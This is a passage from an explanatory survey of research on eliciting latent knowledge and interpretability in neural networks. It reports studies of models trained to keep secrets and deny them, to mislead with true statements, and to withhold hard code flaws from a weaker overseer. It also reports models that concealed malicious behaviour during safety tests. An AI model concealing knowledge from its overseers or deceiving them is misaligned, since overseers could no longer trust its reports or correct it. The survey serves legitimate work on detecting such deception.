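Across ten datasets and five models, the method was right 71.2 percent of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option, were right 67.2 percent of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7 percent of the time. In another test, the researchers tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with wrongly answered questions. One model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent accuracy, while the method's accuracy using that model's activations rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

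The model seems to have still had the right answers when it gave wrong ones. But the unusual prompt may have lowered accuracy for some reason other than the wrong answers in it, because Burns and colleagues found that the models behaved much the same when the opening questions had correct answers. They also did not test the method on models that were actively lying. The result is now mainly of historical interest, as an early sign that activations might reveal more than a model's answers do.

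### Other features that fit equally well

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can reach zero loss without tracking truth. For any rule $h$ that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, a probe could output $p(x^+)=h$ and $p(x^-)=1-h$. The two outputs would always add up to 1, and one would always be 0, so both terms of the loss would be zero. The rule could be whether the answer is yes, or whether the question has an even number of letters. Twenty questions allow $2^{20}$ such rules, about a million, and only one matches the correct answers. A linear probe can't represent every rule, and the theorem doesn't determine which one training will find, so the researchers also ran experiments.

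Researchers gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, and many of them instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic experiment, the prompt included a random opinion of the review from a character called Alice. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. In a third experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the probes then matched Alice's wrong answers about companies and gave correct answers about everything else. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

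Farquhar and colleagues caution that these probes may not be reading Alice's opinion itself. In the second experiment, a probe could get the same results by detecting whether two words in the prompt match. They also found that a standard statistical method gave largely the same answers as contrast-consistent search. That method finds the direction in which the activations vary most and uses no rule about negation. This suggests that the negation rule contributed little and that both methods find whatever feature is most prominent.

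Levinstein and Herrmann had similar trouble when they applied the method to plain sentences and their negations. Their probes reached a low loss but were right only 50 to 57 percent of the time. Most had learned to detect which sentence contained a negation, a difference that the subtraction was meant to remove.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a fix for cases where another feature is more prominent than knowledge. Adding more rules of logic might also exclude crude features such as "Banana". But a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own, just as a human simulator could pass many of the consistency checks in the ELK report. Collin Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few such features, so researchers could list them and pick the one that represents its knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing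 the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text.

### What would count as a belief

Even a probe that is always right may not be detecting what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster predicts prices accurately by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle neither believes those predictions nor invests according to them. Training likewise rewards a probe for being right, so the probe may use any helpful information in the activations, regardless of what the model does with it.

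The same two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), set out four conditions for a belief-like representation in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The representation should be accurate on questions the model is in a position to answer. It should be coherent, so that it classifies "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as both true or both false. It should take the same form across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on plants. Finally, the model should use it to generate its output.

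To test the last condition, researchers could change the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that the probe classifies the statement as false, then ask the model what to carry in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper over an umbrella, it was probably using the representation. Li and colleagues similarly edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board. They knew which moves each board position allowed, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out that nobody understands a language model's overall procedure well enough to say how a belief should affect its output. True beliefs would help both honest and deceptive models.

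A model can also represent a claim without believing it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) explains that a belief is correct only if it is true, whereas it isn't a mistake to imagine something false. To forecast a robbery, the SmartVault's predictor might represent what the thief thinks, what the guard thinks, and what an expert with access to the same sensors would conclude. If the expert is right in every training case, a reporter could learn to read the expert's conclusions instead of the predictor's own. The predictor would use the expert's conclusions, but only to forecast what the expert will do.

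The predictor's belief might also depend on several specialised parts, one of which happens to be right throughout training. A reporter could learn to read only that part and go wrong when the others outweighed it. Other knowledge may not be explicit anywhere in the activations, so the reporter would have to infer it, as a film's audience infers how much time has passed between two scenes. It is hard to say how much inference is too much, but a reporter that read a few easy fragments and guessed the rest could miss much of what the predictor knows.

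In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin (2026) looks for beliefs in models' behavior rather than their activations. Smolin infers a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, from some of a model's outputs, then tests whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. Smolin finds that highly capable models are usefully described as having beliefs in this sense. This is a good reason to take the idea seriously, though a model that consistently pretended to believe something might be just as predictable.

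### Models that make mistakes only for Bob

To compare probing methods, researchers need a model whose answers differ from its knowledge in a known way. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. They trained each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" appeared. In addition problems, the mistake was to accept only sums whose first digit is one too high, such as 21 + 34 = 65.

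In the hardest test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates the situation of an overseer who can check only easy answers but wants the truth about hard questions on which the model is unreliable. It also reproduces the tie between reporters, because a probe that detects the truth and one that detects the model's upcoming answer do equally well on Alice's questions.

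They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true case above a random false one, then calculated how much of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's it had closed:

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{A-A_{\text{Bob}}}{A_{\text{Alice}}-A_{\text{Bob}}}$$

Here $A$ is the probe's score. The other two scores come from probes trained to give Bob's answers on Bob's questions, which averaged 0.53 on the hard questions, and probes trained to give Alice's answers on Alice's questions, which averaged 0.87. The best method scored 0.79 and recovered 75 percent of the gap. It recovered 89 percent when the probe did not have to generalize from easy to hard questions.

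These results come mostly from the middle layers. In later layers, probes sometimes followed the answer the model was about to give. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best one on questions like those used in training. They could make this choice without knowing the true answers to Bob's questions. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54 percent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 percent when trained on everything, including Bob's hard ones. This was a serious disappointment, because the main attraction of a method without labels is that it can learn from hard questions like Bob's.

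They also tried a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC's idea of checking whether a model reaches an answer in the normal way. Their detector learned the usual pattern of probe readings across all layers from Alice's easy questions. It then distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of up to 0.95. It did worst on the datasets where Bob's answers barely differed from Alice's, which suggests that it was detecting more than the difference in names. But it compared statistical patterns without explaining anything, so it tests ARC's goal more than ARC's method.

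Like the human simulator, Bob gives systematically wrong answers while the model has the information to give right ones. But Bob's rules are much simpler than a person's whole model of the world, and his name in the prompt signals when to apply them. Fine-tuning had also taught each model the correct answers for Alice, in the same two-way form that the probe looks for. The experiment is good evidence that a probe can recover knowledge that a model's answers don't reveal. But it doesn't test ontology mismatch, because people already knew all the facts involved, which were about sums, cities and film reviews.

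### Models trained to keep a secret

Unlike a model that is wrong for Bob, the models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) were trained to hide information. They use it while denying that they have it. One kind gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", but never says it. Another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, for example to reply in Polish, without revealing the instruction. The third gives advice suited to a man or a woman while claiming not to know the user's gender. A smaller language model, the auditor, then has to guess the secret.

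In the most effective methods, the researchers started a sentence that would naturally end with the secret and let the model complete it, without reading its activations. When the model had been asked about its secret directly, the auditor used these completions to succeed more than 90 percent of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender, but did less well for the secret word. Methods that read activations, including sparse autoencoders, generally improved on the auditor's unaided guesses but helped less. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a question about its secret without drawing on the secret, so the activations may not contain it.

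Their first draft had reported much better results from activations for the secret word. For that draft, they had trained the word and gender models on very little besides the secrets, which left unusually clear traces. The advantage disappeared when they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. A method can therefore look good simply because the test model was trained too narrowly.

People already understand all three kinds of secret, so the experiment tests only concealment. An auditor guessing a user's gender already has the right concept and needs only the answer, whereas the diamond's owner might not know which concept to ask about.

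### Language models that answer questions about activations

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect, whereas the reporter in the ELK report is supposed to answer any question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues came closer in *Activation Oracles* (2025) by training language models to answer plain-English questions about activations. The researchers record activations from one model, add them to the activations of the trained model, or oracle, at marked positions in its prompt, and follow those positions with a question such as "Is this statement true?"

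The oracle learns from about a million examples to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts from their activations, and predict the words just before or after the text it is reading. Its training includes no activations from models with secrets, but it still identified the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59 and 52 percent. The best oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four tasks, including methods that use only a model's answers. More varied training usually improved the results.

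An oracle might do well without reading what the model believes. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer as any reader of it would, much as a human simulator answers from the video. The secret word is better evidence against this explanation than the encoded instruction, because the word appears nowhere in the prompt. The encoded instruction is in the prompt, so an oracle could in principle reconstruct and decipher it.

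Cywiński and colleagues devised these secrets, so the hidden facts are again familiar to people. The oracle also learned from questions that people or other language models wrote. If a predictor used a concept with no English name, it isn't clear that this training would teach the oracle to describe it.

### Lying, misleading and withholding

It can be hard to show that a test model is really lying. Some researchers have trained models to behave badly whenever a certain phrase appears. Smith and Chughtai (2025) ask whether such a model is deceiving anyone or merely has a conditioned reflex, and suggest that for current models there may be no definite answer. If the behavior is only a reflex, a detector that works on it might fail on a model that deceives people for a purpose.

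Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to meet this objection with 13 models whose written reasoning shows that they believe the opposite of what they tell the user. Cooney first tested four lie detectors on 31 ordinary models that had been told or encouraged to lie. All four worked better on more capable models. On the 13 models that had learned to lie in training, the detectors that used activations or word probabilities did much worse. Only a language model that read the written reasoning still did well, with 82 percent accuracy when true and false cases count equally. It did well partly because Cooney had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs, which also means that the models could express their hidden beliefs in words people understand. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

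A model can also deceive without stating a falsehood. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models reliably do this by making misleading statements. For instance, a system that has taped a photograph over the lens could truthfully report that the camera shows a diamond. A probe that detects only false statements would not flag this report. The owner would have to know to apply the probe to the statement "the diamond is in the room" instead.

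In October 2026, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues presented test models whose knowledge is harder to extract (*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*). They argue that if a few rounds of questioning can extract a secret, researchers can learn little from success about whether the same method would work on a more capable model. Failure is just as uninformative if the model has lost the knowledge. A useful test model should therefore withhold only what its overseer would miss, keep withholding it under pressure, and still show signs of knowing it.

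Their models look for security flaws in computer code. The overseer is a weaker language model that finds about 91 percent of the easy flaws but only 8 percent of the hard ones. Before its special training, the stronger model found about 98 percent of the easy flaws and 71 percent of the hard ones. Afterwards it reported the easy flaws and kept quiet about the hard ones, although it often still identified them in its private reasoning. It resisted attempts to extract the answers much better than earlier test models did, particularly when the attempts used prompting, and it partly resisted further training. Finke and colleagues do not expect it to withstand every method. The attempts they describe used prompting, further training and random changes to the weights, so the results don't show whether a probe or an activation oracle would succeed.

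This is closer to the SmartVault than a secret word is, because the model can find things that its overseer can't. But the code came from public collections in which people had already labelled each flaw with a standard type, such as a memory leak, so the hidden facts were again expressed in human terms. Researchers use questions that human experts can answer because otherwise, as Mallen and colleagues point out, they would have nothing to check a method against. Small artificial worlds such as Othello are one way around this problem, because researchers know the true state even when a network represents it differently.

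## 2023 to 2026: cataloguing the concepts inside a network

Researchers need the concept "the diamond is in the room" and labelled examples of it to train a probe for it, and the probe is little help if the predictor divides up the world differently. Other researchers have tried to first list everything a network represents, then work out what each item means. A complete list would be the network's ontology, and the diamond's owner could search it, as Arbital had hoped programmers might do with a readable world model.

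### More concepts than units

The simplest list of a network's concepts would have one entry for each unit, but many units respond to several unrelated things. One unit in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. The overlap causes little confusion when only a few concepts are present at once.

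Suppose a layer has two units and represents three concepts, each of which adds these amounts to the activations:

| Concept | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 1 | 0 |
| Thief | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Photograph | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If only a thief is present, with strength 2, the activations are (−1, 1.73). The first unit would also be at −1 for a photograph of the same strength, so it can't identify the thief by itself. Someone who knew the three directions could take each row, multiply each activation by the matching number and add the results. That gives −1 for the diamond, 2 for the thief and −1 for the photograph. Replacing the negative numbers with zero leaves only the thief, at the right strength.

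A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to learn such directions from the activations alone. Its encoder turns the activations $a$ into a list of feature strengths $f$, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one entry in a dictionary of directions, which usually has many more entries than the layer has units. Training minimises

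$$L=\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second rewards using few entries. Some newer versions drop the second term and keep only the $k$ strongest entries for each input.

Training uses no labels, so the entries have numbers instead of names. To label an entry, researchers collect the texts in which it is most active, and a person or a language model describes what those texts have in common.

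The objective can also merge concepts. If the diamond and the thief always appear together, each with strength 1, the activations are always (0.5, 0.87). Two separate entries rebuild them at a penalty of $2\lambda$, but a single entry for "robbery" rebuilds them at a penalty of $\lambda$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no objective of this kind can reliably separate features that always occur together without further assumptions. In the guarded room, "the diamond is there" and "the camera shows a diamond" are both true on every ordinary night. To separate them, a dictionary would need data from nights when only one was true, though nobody would have to know which nights those were.

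### From 512 units to millions of features

In 2023 Anthropic researchers applied the method to a single-layer language model and split 512 of its units into more than 4,000 features. A year later they applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* reports many millions of features, from concrete objects to abstract concepts. When the researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought the bridge into its answers to unrelated questions. In later work, Anthropic asked a model for the opposite of "small" in several languages. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in each language, so they seem to represent more than particular words.

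Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and then check safety properties, such as whether the model would ever lie. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that this hope seems to assume a network has one objectively correct list of features.

### Known concepts: worse than a simple probe

In 2024, scaling up sparse autoencoders was one of two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released a large open collection of them for the company's Gemma 2 models. The team then tested whether the autoencoders were better than simpler methods at a practical task.

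In a 2025 progress report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose. Their 4,046 training prompts included some that used tricks to get a model to comply, and some that made harmless requests about harmful text, such as counting its words. The 3,850 prompts in the hardest test came from other collections and used other tricks. The researchers had expected a probe built from a few interpretable features to perform best on these new prompts, because it would have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

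An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new prompts. A probe that used a single dictionary feature couldn't fit the training prompts. One that used about 20 could, but it did clearly worse on the new ones. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when it was given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder had probably discarded relevant information.

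Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the model lacked a single concept of harmful intent or the autoencoder had failed to find it. This and other disappointing results led the team to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that adding sparse autoencoders to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement.

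### A different dictionary every time

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They matched each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible. A pair counted as shared if its directions were within about 46 degrees of each other in both the encoder and the decoder. By this fairly loose standard, two dictionaries of about 33,000 entries for a small model shared 42 percent of their entries, and two of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent.

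About 35 percent of the entries in each of nine dictionaries for the small model appeared in none of the other eight, so these dictionaries did not provide a common list either. Dictionaries overlapped more when they were trained longer and less when they were larger. The older design, which penalises total strength, produced more consistent dictionaries than the one that keeps the $k$ strongest entries. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries had found more than 90 percent overlap.

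Some of the unshared entries tracked real patterns in the text. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was a good guide to which texts would activate it. Its closest match in the second dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Anyone who trained only the second dictionary might have missed the first entry.

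The size of a dictionary also affects what its entries mean. A general entry in a small dictionary may become several specific entries in a larger one. An entry for words that start with "L" can fail to respond to "lion" because another entry already covers that word. The number of concepts researchers find therefore depends partly on how many entries they asked for.

Dictionaries may disagree because a network has a definite set of features and each dictionary finds only some of them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features, and sparse autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of them. Failures of this size could explain much of the disagreement. But there may also be many equally good ways to divide up a network's activations, as there are many ways to divide a country into regions. Paulo and Belrose regard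 a dictionary as a useful division rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses, and Smith and colleagues doubt that a true list exists. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. Wentworth's theorems about natural latents don't settle the matter, because the training objective doesn't require a dictionary entry to be a natural latent.

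On either explanation, an owner who found no entry for camera tampering could not conclude that the predictor did not represent it. This defeats the plan to show that a model never lies by checking a complete list. The instability matters much less to someone who has found an entry that works, since it still works even if another dictionary lacks it.

### Unknown concepts: the case for dictionaries

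Defenders reply that these tests used dictionaries for the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues make this argument in *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts* (2025). Someone who wants to detect harmful intent already has the concept and can label examples, so a probe trained on those labels has an advantage over a dictionary. A dictionary might be more useful to someone who doesn't know what to label.

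Smith and colleagues had one success of this kind when they used their dictionary to find that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have learned this difference instead of harmfulness. *BehaviorBox* (2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on words in context and the probabilities that language models assign to them. Its features are meant to pick out narrow kinds of text on which one model does better than another.

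The defence is reasonable, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods were about as good at spotting accidental patterns and poor-quality data. These discoveries were also "unknown" only in the sense that nobody had noticed them. Anyone who saw the brackets could describe them, whereas a predictor's way of tracking a diamond might be harder to describe.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters lacked

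*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many correspondences between human chess concepts and the activations of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people did not have.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the activations $z_t^+$ along the continuation it preferred with the activations $z_t^-$ along a worse one. They then looked for a direction $v$ that used as few activations as possible and satisfied

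$$v\cdot z_t^+\ge v\cdot z_t^-\quad\text{at every step }t$$

A direction like this might represent something the preferred plan increases, such as piece activity. To find advanced concepts, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one much stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

They kept a concept only if it passed two tests. First, they had to be able to teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the later version's moves. They trained the earlier version on positions that illustrated the concept, then tested it on new ones. It improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. Second, activations from AlphaZero's own games had to reproduce the concept's direction more accurately than activations from human games did. This test removed 27.1 percent of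 the remaining candidates.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or a description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

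| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' total score rose from 25 to 47 percent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but the spread of the 13 results implies a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported. The study had no comparison group trained on unrelated positions, so the lesson may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think such experienced players are less likely to be affected, and call the result a proof of concept.

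In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king so much that White can later sacrifice the queen for less valuable pieces and still have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" and went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four. Schut and colleagues can explain the moves in each puzzle, but they admit it is not obvious what the puzzles have in common.

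*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a longer version of the study, also describes a failed lesson on gaining space despite having less material. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but rejected AlphaZero's move in a puzzle afterwards because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material.

This is unusually direct evidence that people can learn a concept from a network when neither has a word for it. It is still an easy case of ontology mismatch, because AlphaZero and the players had the same board, pieces and goal. The first test also removed almost everything that was hard to teach, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The scoring would be a bigger problem in the SmartVault, where an owner could learn to predict which plan the system would choose without learning whether that plan kept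 the diamond safe.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples, but they could not easily discuss what they had learned. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for machine concepts, so that people can refer to them briefly in ordinary sentences. They think this would also reduce confirmation bias. For example, researchers gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a single activation that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A new word would have been a reminder that the activation probably differed from sentiment in ways they had yet to discover.

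Hewitt and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that machines will come to share human concepts as they improve. They expect the gap to widen again once machines surpass people, and cite a surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo, for which people still lack the general concept. The second is that existing words are adequate if the description is long enough. They grant that this may be possible, but ask the reader to imagine describing a house every time instead of saying "house".

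A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers. Hewitt and colleagues add a new word and train only its numbers, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. To capture a model's own standard for a good answer, they had Google's Gemma rate several of its answers to each prompt, then trained a new word on the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. Gemma rated its answers 3.8 on average when asked for "extremely" good ones by this standard, and 3.2 when asked for the opposite. The difference is small, though Gemma gave most answers a 4.

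In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked the model what its new words meant. They had trained one word to produce single-sentence answers, and Gemma listed "lack" among the word's synonyms. When they asked for "a lack answer" instead, the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because it makes models brief but doesn't mean "brief" to people. Gemma's longer descriptions of seven new words reproduced an average of 83 percent of the intended change in behaviour, compared with 92 percent for the words themselves.

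Most of these words stood for things that people could already name, such as flattery and short answers. Even for Gemma's idea of a good answer, the researchers had to decide to ask for ratings. To create a word for an unfamiliar concept, someone would first have to find pairs of examples that differ in that concept. The method that Schut and colleagues used on AlphaZero is one way to find them.

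### Plain-language methods in 2026

Anthropic says that its early research focused on mapping the mechanisms inside models, but that it now increasingly applies its methods to real models to learn why they behave as they do. Two of its 2026 publications describe activations directly in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that earlier tools, including sparse autoencoders, taught Anthropic's researchers a great deal but produced complex output that still needed interpretation.

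*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the model under study. One writes a description of an activation vector, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Unlike activation oracles, this method doesn't need questions with known answers, although both copies first learn from summaries that another Claude model wrote. After this first stage, the rebuilt vectors account for 30 to 40 percent of the variation in the originals. Further training raises this to 60 to 80 percent.

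The researchers used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version had sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. The descriptions also contained references to being tested when the model's answers did not. These references were more common in tests than in real use, and less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

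The largest group of ELK prize winners had proposed something similar, and ARC had objected that a reporter could pass on information in code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their reconstruction objective requires readable or truthful descriptions. They keep the descriptions readable by starting from ordinary summaries and penalising large departures from the model's earlier way of writing. Some descriptions are still false, and when a text mentions a dynasty, the description may name a king who doesn't appear in it. The general theme is usually right, but the owner of the diamond needs accurate details, because a real diamond and a photograph of one have much the same theme.

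The second method, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measures how changing an activation affects the words a model is likely to produce, now or later. Averaging these effects over a thousand prompts gives a direction for each item in the model's vocabulary. The paper calls this set of directions the Jacobian lens. During safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" that did not appear in the model's answers. When the researchers suppressed the representations of these words, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had otherwise concealed. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

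The basic form of the lens covers only concepts that match a single vocabulary item, and most of the model's features lie outside the part of the activations it reads. The lens and the natural language autoencoder are both easier to use than a numbered dictionary because they start from human language, but this is a weakness if the network has a concept that human language lacks. The lens would at best show nearby words. The autoencoder could combine words into a new description, but it might also miss the concept, because it fails to reconstruct 20 to 40 percent of the variation.

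### Which interpretation is correct

Suppose a dictionary entry is active on every night when the diamond is safe and inactive whenever someone visibly steals it. A researcher could label it "the diamond is there" or "a person watching would think the diamond is there", and both labels would fit every example. Choosing between them is the same problem as choosing between the direct translator and the human simulator, so Christiano and colleagues' argument applies to interpretability too. Researchers with access to the activations still need a way to tell which interpretation is correct, and checking additional familiar cases can't provide one.

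Researchers could change the entry and see what else changes. Switching it off should alter the predicted weight on the pedestal if it represents the diamond, or the guard's next action if it represents what the guard believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a similar test on a model that was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in a description of the model's activations, then turned the edited description back into activations. This redirected the rhyme about half the time.

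This is better evidence than a plausible label, but it tests how a description affects the model, not what a person would understand from it. The word "lack", for example, passed a similar test as a synonym for a word that meant "in a single sentence".
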